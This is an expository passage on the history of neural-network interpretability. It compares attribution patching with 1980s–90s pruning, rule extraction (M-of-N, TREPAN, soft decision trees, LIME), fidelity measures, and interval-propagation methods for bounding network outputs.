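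The citations do not show whether this was a rediscovery. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) cites neither *Skeletonization* nor *Optimal Brain Damage*, but it does cite a survey of pruning. Kramár and colleagues, who include Nanda, credit the first-order estimate to two papers from 2016 and 2017 as well as to Nanda's post. So by 2024 people working on attribution patching knew that others had already used the estimate. Nanda may have worked it out independently, since it is the obvious first step for anyone who knows calculus and wants to avoid running a model a billion times.

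### Old failures in the new estimate

The vanishing derivative came up again in 2023, when Syed and colleagues wanted to score every connection between a model's parts and compare the result with ACDC, an automated method that finds circuits by exact patching. The recommended measure for ACDC was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs before and after patching. It is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so the unpatched model sits at a minimum, where every derivative is zero. Syed and colleagues switched to measures such as the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers. Mozer and Smolensky had earlier solved the problem the same way, by choosing a measure that isn't flat at the starting point.

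Saturation causes a different kind of error. An output unit with the S-shaped curve and a total input of 6a has an output of 0.998 when a = 1. The slope there predicts that removing a would lower the output by 0.015, but it falls to 0.5, a drop more than 30 times as large. Kramár and colleagues found this error in attention heads that already give nearly all their attention to one token. Their fix recalculates the attention pattern exactly and uses the derivative only for the rest of the model.

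*Neural Nets Tell Why*, a 1991 magazine article for programmers by Klimasauskas, tested a network's inputs by changing each one slightly. It warned that an input with no effect might still matter in combination with others. If none of the changes affected the output, it advised making them larger until one did.

How much these errors matter depends on how the estimates are used. Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects on a small model that completes Python documentation, and found a weak relation (R² of 0.27). Yet across three tasks, ranking connections by the estimate recovered the known circuits better overall than ACDC. As in 1989, poor estimates of size can still give a useful ranking. Nanda recommends the method only for finding candidates, which are then checked by exact patching. This check can weed out false alarms, but it will miss important parts whose estimates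 are near zero, because they are never selected as candidates.

Several groups have tried to improve the estimate. *RelP* (2025) replaces the derivatives with coefficients from another method of tracing a network's output back to its parts. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether the errors found in a few exact patches can be used to correct the remaining estimates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term ½δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and H holds the second derivatives. Le Cun and colleagues used the same term for weights in *Optimal Brain Damage*, while Zhang and Wang apply it to activations and at a far larger scale. They cite a 1994 paper for the fast way to calculate it, but not *Optimal Brain Damage*.

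Their main finding is that the correction has to use the curvature of the whole network after the patched part. The curvature of the neuron's own activation function had a correlation of only 0.04 with that curvature, and correcting with the neuron's curvature made the estimates much worse. The full correction works better when the change from a to a′ is divided into small steps. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

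| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

On Pythia, a single step overshot and doubled the error. Le Cun and colleagues had the same problem with higher-order terms when they deleted larger weights. On Gemma, most of the error remained even with five steps. A slower method that averages derivatives along the whole path from a to a′ did no better there, at 40.6%, so something other than the second-order term is probably causing the error.

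### When one unit can stand in for another

Changing one unit at a time can miss an effect that units have together, even if the effect of each change is estimated perfectly. Suppose a network's output is min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1, so the total is 2 and the output is capped at 1. Removing either unit leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Exact removal of one unit at a time therefore gives both units a relevance of zero. The derivative does too, because the function is flat at this point. The second derivative is also zero, so the second-order correction adds nothing.

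Adding up separate effects can also overstate the effect of removing both units. If the output is max(0, a + b − 1), both units have to be on for the output to be 1, and removing either one lowers it to 0. The separate effects add up to 2, but removing both units lowers the output by only 1.

One remedy is to remove units in every possible order and average the drop each causes when removed. This average is the Shapley value, from game theory. In the backup network, whichever unit is removed first causes no drop and the other causes a drop of 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

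| Output | Drop without a | Drop without b | Drop without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values add up correctly, but they are the same whether units back each other up, work separately or depend on each other. To tell these cases apart, one has to examine the joint removals themselves. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, since n units have 2ⁿ subsets, and even NETtalk's 80 hidden units have about 10²⁴.

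As a practical compromise, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the parts their estimate ranked as unimportant, to put a statistical limit on what the estimate missed. If each part has an even chance of being in a group, a quarter of the groups will contain both a and b and reveal the pair.

Skeletonization is partly protected because it removes one unit, retrains the network and recalculates the relevances. Once a is removed, b becomes essential and stays. Syed and colleagues instead score all connections once and keep the highest, which would discard both a and b in the backup network. They suggest running ACDC afterwards on the remaining connections, but this can't restore a connection that has already been discarded.

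Mozer and Smolensky may have seen backups without identifying them. They were surprised that removing a hidden unit often left performance above their criterion, even without retraining, and concluded that their networks weren't spreading the solution over all the available units. But a network with backups would behave the same way. Removing pairs of units would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

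In larger networks the backup may become active only when it is needed, which researchers call self-repair. For example, suppose two units have activations a and b = ReLU(1 − a), and the output is a + b. At a = 0.8, b is 0.2 and the output is 1. Setting a to 0 raises b to 1, so the output stays at 1. If b were held at 0.2, setting a to 0 would lower the output by 0.8. This drop is a's direct effect, and the rise in b cancels it.

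Kramár and colleagues measured this kind of cancellation in language models because it can also spoil the estimate. When a large direct effect and a large opposing indirect effect nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimated total far too small. To reduce this error, they repeated the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the derivative through that layer, and averaged the absolute values of the results. Among the worst underestimates this corrected, two parts had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. A third had no direct effect, so its underestimate needs another explanation. These cases were chosen because the estimate had failed, so we can't infer much from them about how common self-repair is.

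### What a lesion can show about organisation

Neuropsychologists have long had to draw conclusions from brain damage. If one patient loses ability X but keeps Y, and another loses Y but keeps X, they call the pattern a double dissociation. It suggests, but does not prove, that X and Y depend on separate modules. A researcher who finds one attention head that matters only for grammar and another only for arithmetic has the same kind of evidence.

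Two shared units are enough to produce a double dissociation. Suppose units p and q are both 1, and the network does X correctly if 2p + q is at least 2, and Y correctly if p + 2q is at least 2. Removing p leaves totals of 1 for X and 2 for Y, so only X fails. Removing q makes only Y fail. Yet both units contribute to both abilities. If p weakens to 0.6, X still works with a total of 2.2, but only because of q. A double dissociation does show that the two abilities rely on the units to different degrees, which a single patient or a single ablation could not establish, but it doesn't show that each unit serves only one ability. Partial damage, such as weakening p, is a better test of that than complete removal.

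### Making networks small enough to read

Mozer and Smolensky also wanted skeletonization to make networks easier to understand. They argued that a simple network that is right in 95% of cases may be preferable to a complex one that is always right. In one test, a network learned to sort drawings of trains into eastbound and westbound from seven features. Six of the features were partly related to the answer, and the trained network used nearly all the inputs. Either of two rules, each using only two features, was enough to sort the trains perfectly. Skeletonization left only one of these pairs of features in all 100 runs, whereas removing inputs at random would do so 9.5% of the time.

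The original network combined many features. Repeated cutting and retraining left a small, readable network that used one of two equally good rules. That rule works, and it is how the small network sorts trains, but the large network had not been using it.

Other researchers made training itself favour simpler networks, as Rumelhart and colleagues had when they shrank every weight slightly after each change. *Information Measure Based Skeletonisation* distinguishes this approach, which adds a penalty to the error, from methods that remove parts after training. The form of the penalty determines whether small weights shrink proportionally faster than large ones. If every weight shrinks by 1% at each step, a weight of 2 and a weight of 0.01 keep the same ratio and neither reaches zero. If every weight instead loses 0.001, the small one reaches zero after ten steps, while the large one is still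 1.99. Le Cun and colleagues report that several early schemes shrank small weights disproportionately fast, but complain that such schemes slowed learning and needed careful adjustment to avoid catastrophic effects. Mozer and Smolensky had avoided adding a penalty because it was hard to balance against the error.

Pruning also sometimes made rule extraction possible, according to Hassibi and Stork. In their history, Mueller and colleagues cite *Skeletonization* as an example of pruning a network until a person could understand it. Interpretability researchers have therefore not entirely forgotten the paper, but they remember it for the pruning rather than for the estimate.

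Training for sparse weights is again an active area of research, and Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey lists it among methods that make models interpretable by design. It shares a principle with the older work, which also aimed for a network with few enough connections to follow. Reading a sparse model explains the model people use if the sparse model is the one in use. The trains example is a reason for caution when the sparse model is a smaller stand-in for a dense one.

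## Copying a network into rules or a decision tree

Pruning leaves a smaller network to interpret, while rule extraction turns a trained network into something people already know how to read, such as a list of if-then rules or a decision tree. One way to do this is to translate each unit's weights into a rule. Another is to ignore the weights and fit a readable model to the network's outputs on many inputs.

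### Rules from the weights

Suppose a unit has three inputs, each either 0 or 1 with a weight of 4, and switches on when their weighted total exceeds 6. One active input gives a total of 4, which isn't enough, but two give 8. The unit is therefore on whenever at least 2 of its 3 inputs are on. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, looked for rules of this form, called M-of-N rules, in trained networks.

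Earlier methods searched for every set of inputs that could switch a unit on, and wrote a separate rule for each set. The unit above needs three rules, and a unit that requires at least 5 of 10 inputs needs 252. Towell and Shavlik report that when Saito and Nakano tried this in 1988, they got more than 400 rules for a single output, even though they allowed at most four conditions per rule.

The M-of-N method was designed for networks that start out with some structure. A program called KBANN took a set of roughly correct rules and built a network to match, with large weights for the conditions in the rules and small weights elsewhere. Training then adjusted all the weights to fit the data, and the M-of-N method turned the result back into rules. For a unit with weights of 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 and a threshold of 6, the steps go like this:

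1. Group similar weights. Here the three large ones form one group and the four small ones another.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, which gives 4 and 0.4.
3. Delete any group that can't change whether the unit is on. The small weights add at most 1.6. With one large input on, the total is at most 5.6, and with two it is already 8, so the small group never matters. A further test switches off each group on the training examples and deletes those that no example needs.
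4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have shifted when units switch on.
5. Write the unit as a rule: it is on if 4 times the number of true conditions exceeds 6.
6. Simplify the rule where possible, here to "at least 2 of 3".

The method assumes that every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off, and that training has not changed what any unit stands for. The second assumption allows the extracted rules to keep the names from the original rules. If a unit came to stand for something else during training, its rule will have a misleading name.

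Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from genetics. The first was recognising promoters, short stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. They had 106 sequences, half of them promoters, and a set of rules from the biological literature that recognised none of the promoters. The second was finding splice junctions, the boundaries of the DNA that cells cut out when making proteins, using 1,000 examples. For promoters, the method reduced a network of about 3,000 connections to nine rules, while an older search method produced 322. The nine rules included nothing from the rules in the literature about the overall twist of the DNA, and Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the twist matters less than biologists had supposed.

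On new sequences, the promoter rules were about as accurate as the network. The splice-junction rules were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Towell, Craven and Shavlik had also found in an earlier version of the work, *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1991), that the rules did worse than the network on the training examples and slightly better on new ones. The network had probably picked up accidental patterns in the training data through its many small weights, and the extraction deleted them. When Towell and Shavlik later changed the training to reduce this overfitting, the promoter rules lost their advantage.

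That helps anyone who wants accurate rules, but it is less helpful for learning what the network does. Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity, which is how often the rules give the same answer as the network. On the training examples, it was 93% for splice junctions and 99% for promoters. But on the examples the network got wrong, the rules agreed with it only 31% and 10% of the time, respectively, so they would have failed to predict most of its mistakes. Overall fidelity was high mainly because the network and the rules were both usually right.

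An artificial test shows the same thing. In one of the "MONKS" problems, an example belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. Expressing this takes 15 ordinary rules but only two M-of-N conditions (at least 2 of 6, and not at least 3 of 6). Towell and Shavlik gave KBANN damaged versions of the correct rules, trained the networks and extracted new rules. In seven of the 15 versions, the network couldn't even learn its training data. For the rest, in every case they plotted where the method learned the problem, it recovered the correct rules, usually from fewer examples than the network needed to get every case right. So the extracted rules were sometimes perfect while the network was still making mistakes, which means they described the problem more accurately than they described the network.

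The need for a network built from rules was a serious restriction. In 1993, Craven and Shavlik, in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, avoided it with a training method that pulls the weights of an ordinary network into groups, which the M-of-N method can then turn into rules. Their approach still requires control over the network's training.

### TREPAN: asking the network

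The next year, Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* treated extraction as a learning problem instead of searching the weights. A trained network will classify any input, including an invented one, so a program can query it as many times as needed. Their 1995 algorithm, TREPAN, uses these queries to build a decision tree.

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. Programs usually build the tree from a fixed set of examples, which run out quickly. If each test splits the examples in half, only about 31 of 1,000 examples remain for choosing each test after five levels, which is often too few to choose well. TREPAN generates more inputs that would reach that point in the tree and uses the network to label them. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik used at least 1,000 examples,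 real or generated, to choose each test.

TREPAN generates an input by drawing a random value for each feature, based on how often each value occurs in the training data. The values must also fit the answers already given on the way down the tree. Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a five-year-old patient with the blood pressure of an 80-year-old. The network labels these inputs too, and the tree then uses some of its few questions on cases that don't matter.

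TREPAN's questions can be M-of-N conditions. It starts with the best single condition, a, and tries adding others. Adding b gives either "at least 1 of a and b" or "at least 2 of a and b", and it keeps going as long as the split improves. It also chooses where to grow the tree next by giving each possible branching point n a priority:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the point, and fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network there. A point that 40% of inputs reach with 95% fidelity scores 0.02, while one that 10% reach with 60% fidelity scores 0.04, so TREPAN works on the smaller group first. It stops at a point when, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the inputs there belong to one class, or when the tree reaches a size limit (15 questions in the experiments).

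Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that grew trees from the training data alone. The four tasks were to diagnose heart disease, recognise promoters, identify protein-coding DNA, and predict US Congress members' parties from their votes.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
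| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and the difference was significant on all but promoters. They were also small. For protein coding, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 questions and C4.5's averaged 155, though some of TREPAN's questions had several conditions.

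These figures also imply how many of its network's mistakes each tree repeated. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the test sequences. There are only two possible answers, so whenever they disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The network was 3 points more accurate overall, so it was right in 8.65 of those 14.3 points and the tree in the other 5.65. The network was wrong on 9.4% of all the sequences. The tree was right on 5.65 of those 9.4 points, so it repeated the other 3.75, or 40% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation for voting gives 83%. The promoter tree is therefore a much poorer guide to where its network goes wrong, though its fidelity is only 10 points lower (86% against 96%).

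Rare behaviour is a harder problem for any method that only queries the network. If a network does something unusual on one input in 100,000, then 1,000 random inputs have a 99% chance of missing it. TREPAN would then stop splitting the branch with no sign that anything was missed, and a fidelity test on a few hundred examples would almost certainly miss the behaviour too.

Since TREPAN doesn't use the network's internals, it works on any kind of classifier. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, applied it to groups of networks, to a network that predicted exchange rates, and to one that controlled elevators. Craven also compared TREPAN's method of generating inputs with simpler methods, so the choice of inputs was already being studied by 1996.

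### Soft trees, local models and concepts

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), twenty-two years after TREPAN, Frosst and Hinton used a network to train a different kind of tree. Each branching point works like a single unit with an S-shaped activation curve. It takes the whole input and outputs the probability of going right. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. Because every step is smooth, back-propagation can train the whole tree at once, whereas TREPAN builds its tree one question at a time.

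The training targets combine the correct answers with the network's output probabilities, which carry more information than a single label. For an untidy handwritten 3, the network might give 8 a probability of 20% and 1 almost none, so the tree can learn which digits look alike.

| Task | Tree trained on data alone | Tree trained with the network | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
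| Outcome of Connect 4 games | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |
| Capital letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Frosst and Hinton report accuracy but not fidelity, although the accuracies limit what the fidelity could be. On digits, the tree and the network must agree on between 96.0% and 97.6% of the test images. On letters, the tree copied a group of several networks, and it must disagree with the group on at least 14.9% of examples because it is that much less accurate. The letter tree is therefore a poor description of the group, even if it is a better tree than one trained without help.

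It is also harder to read than TREPAN's trees. Classifying a digit can depend on eight sets of weights, each with one weight for each of the image's 784 pixels. Frosst and Hinton show the weights as pictures, and some are easy to follow. One set separates 3 from 8 by checking the places where strokes would close the loops. On Connect 4, the first set separates games played around the edges of the board from games played in the centre. But a path of eight pictures is a lot to keep in mind, and people may see patterns in them that the weights don't measure.

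LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) explains a single prediction rather than the whole network. It makes many small changes to one input, collects the network's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). The linear model's weights show which parts of the input mattered for that prediction. LIME can explain predictions from a network that is far too complicated for a small tree, but each explanation may not hold for other inputs. For the |x| network from earlier, LIME's line slopes up around x = 3 and down around x = −3. If the changed inputs are spread evenly around zero, the line is flat and x seems to have no effect.

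LIME also shares a weakness with TREPAN. Sawant and Krejčí note that LIME often treats the features of an input as independent when they are closely related in real data. The changed inputs can then be ones that would never occur in practice, like TREPAN's five-year-old patient. Sawant and Krejčí also object that two classifiers with similar accuracy can get very different explanations for the same data. This isn't necessarily a fault, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, as the two rules that sorted Mozer and Smolensky's trains did, and good explanations of them should then differ.

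Other researchers kept the tree but changed its inputs. TREPAN's tests make sense when the inputs are votes or blood pressure, but people learn nothing from a test on a single pixel. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree for CNN* (2022) belongs to a line of work that first extracts concepts, such as parts of objects, from an image network's activations, and then trains a shallow tree on those concepts to predict the network's answers. This adds another possible source of error, because the tree can only be as clear as the concepts are.

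Researchers are still trying to extract explicit rules from networks in 2026. The review by Sawant and Krejčí connects mechanistic interpretability with neuro-symbolic methods that translate a network's internal representations into rules a computer can run.

### Who cited TREPAN

Many later methods build on TREPAN and credit it. *X-TREPAN* (2015) extends it, and the 2022 paper on concepts names it as one of the earliest works to combine a decision tree with a neural network. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists several more methods derived from it. For example, Dancey and colleagues kept TREPAN's sampling but used a different tree-building program, and Faifer and colleagues added fuzzy conditions and new ways to generate inputs.

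Frosst and Hinton's 2017 paper does not cite TREPAN. For the idea of training one model on another's outputs, it cites papers from 2006 and 2015. Both it and the TREPAN paper note that the lower parts of a tree get too little data, and both propose using the network to label extra inputs. Frosst and Hinton suggest creating these inputs with a generative model, which could avoid the impossible patients that TREPAN generates. The two methods use the same principle with different kinds of tree. It is uncertain whether this was a rediscovery. TREPAN was easier to find than a Hitachi patent, because it appeared in the proceedings of one of the main conferences on neural networks. The most useful thing the 2017 paper could have taken from TREPAN was its reporting of fidelity, which measures how often the tree agrees with the network.

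### How to judge a copy

By 1995 there were enough extraction methods that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed a common way to compare them. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, lists their five criteria: how far the method looks inside the network, the quality of the rules, what the rules can express, how easily the method transfers to other networks and how much computation it needs. M-of-N looks at every unit, and TREPAN looks at none. Rule quality in turn has four parts:

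- **Accuracy:** how often the rules are right on new examples.
- **Fidelity:** how often they match the network.
- **Consistency:** whether rules extracted after different training runs give the same answers.
- **Comprehensibility:** how many rules there are, and how many conditions each one has.

A single fidelity figure can be misleading when one answer is rare. In one of Diederich's experiments, a support vector machine (another kind of classifier) was used to recognise a particular emotion in business news. Diederich trained a decision tree on its answers for 120 articles, only eight of which were positive. The tree matched 98.3% of these answers, but only 86.7% on articles left out of its training, where it got nearly all the positive ones wrong. A rule that always answered "no" would have matched 93.3%.

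Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that accuracy and fidelity can conflict. When the network gets an example wrong, the rules lose accuracy if they repeat the mistake and fidelity if they correct it. Zhou traced the problem to researchers mixing up two goals. One is to get an accurate model that people can read, using the network as a tool, and fidelity is irrelevant to that. The other is to understand the network itself, in which case accuracy doesn't matter. For this second goal, rules that are more accurate than the network are a bad sign, because they can't be describing how it works.

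Towell and Shavlik's rules succeeded as a theory of DNA, but they often disagreed with the network on the examples it got wrong, which makes them a worse description of the network. Frosst and Hinton wanted a model to use in place of the network, so it was reasonable for them to report accuracy. An auditor who wants to know what a deployed network will do needs a measure of fidelity, with a separate figure for the cases the network gets wrong.

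Zhou kept consistency as a criterion for both goals, but it has a similar problem. If two training runs produce networks that rely on different rules, as could happen with the trains, faithful copies of those networks should disagree on some new examples. A method that extracted the same rules from both networks would therefore be more consistent but less faithful.

Craven and Shavlik (1999) argued in *Rule Extraction* that, after nearly a decade of active research, rule extraction had not had the impact it should have had, and that researchers commonly overlooked several issues. They had already complained in their TREPAN paper that most methods required a special kind of network or training, and that several of the others produced far too many rules to understand. TREPAN dealt with both complaints, but only by limiting the tree to 15 questions, which must eventually reduce fidelity as the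 networks' tasks get harder.

### Why a small, exact copy is hard to find

Golea showed in 1996 that extracting the shortest set of ordinary if-then rules from a trained network is computationally hard in the worst case. According to Diederich's summary, Golea also showed that finding the best M-of-N rule is hard even for a single-layer network, and that the running time of Craven and Shavlik's 1994 algorithm can grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

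Finding the shortest correct description of a network is hard because a program that could always do it would also solve the satisfiability problem, which is to tell whether any inputs make a given logical formula true. Nobody knows a way to solve that problem in polynomial time. Any logical formula, such as "(a or b) and (not a or c)", can easily be turned into a network that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 otherwise, because single units can compute "and", "or" and "not". If no inputs make the formula true, the shortest correct description of the network is "always 0", so finding the shortest description would show whether the formula can be true. A version of this problem arises in TREPAN when it generates inputs that satisfy all the conditions on a branch. TREPAN avoids it by restricting which features a branch can use more than once.

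The same argument applies to circuits. If the formula can never be true, the network always outputs 0, so a circuit with no hidden units reproduces its behaviour. Finding the smallest circuit that matches a network on every possible input is therefore at least as hard as satisfiability. In practice, researchers check a circuit only on a chosen set of prompts, which removes the difficulty of matching every input but still leaves a huge number of candidate circuits. Methods such as ACDC and attribution patching test or score parts of the network separately instead of trying every candidate, so they can't guarantee finding the smallest circuit.

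Typical networks may have structure that makes them easier to copy than worst-case results suggest. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) studies networks that implicitly compute a decision tree. It assumes that a weighted sum of the network's activations can indicate whether an input has followed a given path from the tree's root. Under this assumption, an algorithm can recover the tree in polynomial time, although learning a decision tree from scratch is hard in general. The algorithm does this by using the network's activations, which TREPAN does not use. How much this helps in practice depends on whether real networks represent their intermediate steps this way, and on whether a tree of manageable size can describe them.

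### Copying behaviour and finding the algorithm

Many interpretability researchers would object that even a perfect copy shows only what the network does, not how it does it. Sawant and Krejčí make this objection to LIME and similar methods, and Frosst and Hinton concede that it applies to their own tree, which they say works "in a completely different way" from the network.

The objection is decisive against methods that only query the network. The three networks from earlier that all compute |x| between −1 and 1 have different weights but the same outputs, so TREPAN would build the same tree for all three if it queried them on the same inputs in that range. Sampling more inputs there would not distinguish them. The objection is weaker against M-of-N, which derives its rules from particular units. But M-of-N also changes the weights and retrains the thresholds, so its rules describe a simplified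 version of the network.

A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis may only need to know which symptoms lead to which answer, and a faithful tree shows that. The internal algorithm matters more when someone wants to repair a network or predict what it will do on inputs unlike any in the tests, because two networks can agree on every test and still behave differently on other inputs.

The objection still partly applies to current mechanistic methods, because the replacement models used to build attribution graphs are also copies. They copy each layer's output instead of only the final answer, which rules out many, but not all, wrong accounts of how the network works.

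## Carrying ranges of values through a network

TREPAN tries one input at a time, so it can miss rare behaviour. Interval propagation avoids this by starting with a range for each input feature instead of a single value, then calculating, for every unit, a range that must contain its activation. If the whole output range lies above the decision threshold, every input within the starting ranges gets the same answer, including untested ones.

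### When a loan decision is final

Lenders often have to decide on an application when some of the applicant's details are missing. *A neural network with expert system functionality* (Levey, 1992) describes a way to find out whether the missing details could change the decision. It is a European patent application by HNC, a San Diego company that later merged into the credit-scoring firm Fair Isaac. It claims priority from an application of 27 July 1990, which its American counterpart, *Neural network having expert system functionality*, continues. The method is therefore little more than a year younger than Hitachi's causal index.

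The program uses the value of each known input and a range for each missing one, such as the lowest to the highest value in the data. It then works forward through the network, calculating the lowest and highest totals each unit can receive. For the lowest total, it multiplies each positive weight by the lowest activation of the unit sending the signal, and each negative weight by the highest, then adds the results. For the highest total, it does the reverse. Suppose a unit has weights of 2 and −3, the first sending unit's activation lies between 0 and 1, and the second's lies between 1 and 2. The lowest total is 2 × 0 − 3 × 2 = −6, and the highest is 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −1. The activation curve never falls as the total rises, so its values at −6 and −1 are the lowest and highest possible activations. The program uses this range in the same way to calculate the next layer.

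Levey called a decision a "conclusion" once the missing details could no longer change it. An approval is a conclusion if the lowest possible output is above the threshold. If the network chooses between several answers, the lowest possible score of the chosen answer must be above the highest possible score of every other answer.

Levey's example was a network with 13 inputs, three hidden units and one output, trained on earlier loans. One applicant had two details missing, but the program could still conclude that the loan should be approved, and the applicant did repay it. With only the eight details from the credit report, the network still favoured approval, but the program could no longer rule out rejection. It gave approval a "certainty" of 47.4%. This figure measures how far the lower bound on the output has risen from the lowest possible output towards the threshold. One of the patent's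 claims misleadingly describes it as a probability that the decision will stand, but the calculation ignores how likely different missing values are.

The program could also explain a conclusion. It treated each known detail as missing in turn and measured how far the bound moved. Then it removed details one after another, starting with the one that mattered least, until the conclusion no longer held. Levey called the details that were still needed the "minimal premises". For the loan applicant, the program could leave out only one of the 11 known details, the time in the credit file, so the explanation still included the other 10.

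The premises are always sufficient, provided the missing values lie within the assumed ranges. But they aren't always minimal, because the program stops at the first detail it can't remove, even though it might have been able to remove a later one. In a network with hidden units, the effect of removing one detail depends on which others are already missing.

Levey also used the bounds to generate general rules. The program searched through combinations of input values and kept those in which every value was needed to guarantee the decision. For each continuous input, it tried a low, a medium and a high value, and also tried leaving the input unknown. With 13 inputs, there are up to 4¹³ (about 67 million) combinations, although the search could often stop early. One resulting rule listed six values that guaranteed approval whatever the other seven were. However, "high" means one particular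 number, such as the one three quarters of the way up the range. The guarantee therefore covers only applicants with exactly those six values, and may not hold if one value is slightly higher.

### Why the ranges come out too wide

Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two hidden units h₁ and h₂ both equal x, and the output is h₁ − h₂. The output is always 0. But Levey's calculation gives each hidden unit a range of 0 to 1, so the output's range is 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but loose, because they include the case where h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, which can't happen when both equal the same x.

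This affects the explanations too. If the threshold is 0.5, the output is always below it, but the program can't establish this until it has the value of x. It would then list x as a necessary premise, even though x has no effect.

The causal index example used this same network, and adding up absolute values there gave x an importance of 2. The range from −1 to 1 also has a width of 2, for the same reason. As long as every unit is active, interval propagation multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path and adds up the products, so opposing paths widen the range when they should cancel.

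The problem grows with depth. For example, a network might have two units in each layer, one computing the sum of the two units below and the other computing their difference. After two layers, the units hold 2x₁ and 2x₂, so the true ranges are twice as wide as the inputs' ranges, but the calculated ranges are four times as wide. The ratio of calculated to true width doubles every two layers, so after 20 layers the calculated ranges are 1,024 times as wide as the true ones.

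### Proving a rule by contradiction

Thrun reduced this looseness in 1994 by also working backwards from the output. The method, validity interval analysis, checks rules such as "if each input lies in this range, the output is below 0.5". To prove a rule, it assumes that the rule is false and looks for a contradiction. For the network above, it assumes that the output is at least 0.5:

1. If h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.5 and both units lie between 0 and 1, then h₁ must be at least 0.5 and h₂ at most 0.5.
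2. Both units equal x, so x must be exactly 0.5.
3. Both hidden units are then 0.5 and the output is 0, which contradicts the assumption. The rule is true.

If the rule is that the output is below 0.1, the same steps narrow x first to between 0.1 and 0.9, then to between 0.2 and 0.8, and so on until no possible values are left.

In general, Thrun first inverts the activation function to convert the range of each unit's activation into a range for its total, the weighted sum of the activations in the layer below. All the limits on those activations are then linear, so linear programming can find the largest and smallest value each activation can take within them. The forward pass uses this method to narrow the ranges in the layer above, and the backward pass uses it to narrow those in the layer below. Ranges can only shrink, and the passes repeat until the ranges stop shrinking or a contradiction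 appears.

If the method finds no contradiction, the rule may still be true. Thrun warned that considering each layer separately makes the method too conservative. For example, take inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and hidden units h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = x₁ + x₂. The output, h₁ + h₂ − h₃, is always 0. Assume again that it is at least 0.5. The backward pass lowers the upper limit of h₃ to 1.5, but can't narrow any range further. The upper layer still allows h₁ = h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 0, because each value is within its own range. No pair of inputs produces all three values at once, but ranges for individual units can't express that.

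Thrun suggested two ways of finding rules to check. One starts from a single example and widens the ranges around it as long as the proof still works. The other starts with a rule that covers everything, such as "every input is in class C", and splits the ranges into smaller pieces whenever the proof fails.

The main test used the first approach on a robot arm with five joints. Thrun trained a network on 8,192 examples to calculate the position of the arm's tip from its joint angles. Some combinations of angles would drive the arm into the table, and the rules were meant to separate these from the safe ones. One rule said that the arm was safe if the second joint was at 90.5° or less and the third at 27.3° or less, whatever the angles of the other three. To produce this rule, the method started from a single position with an upper and a lower limit for each joint, then removed eight of the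 ten limits. The rule covered 17.1% of all combinations.

Covering the rest was much harder. Thrun writes that 11 rules were enough, on average, to cover over half the space. The table in the same paper gives lower figures:

| Rules extracted | Share of the space covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The two accounts conflict, but they agree that the easy part goes quickly and the rest very slowly. Because each rule describes a box and the boundary between safe and unsafe angles is curved, the boxes have to keep shrinking as they approach it, and no finite number would fill the space.

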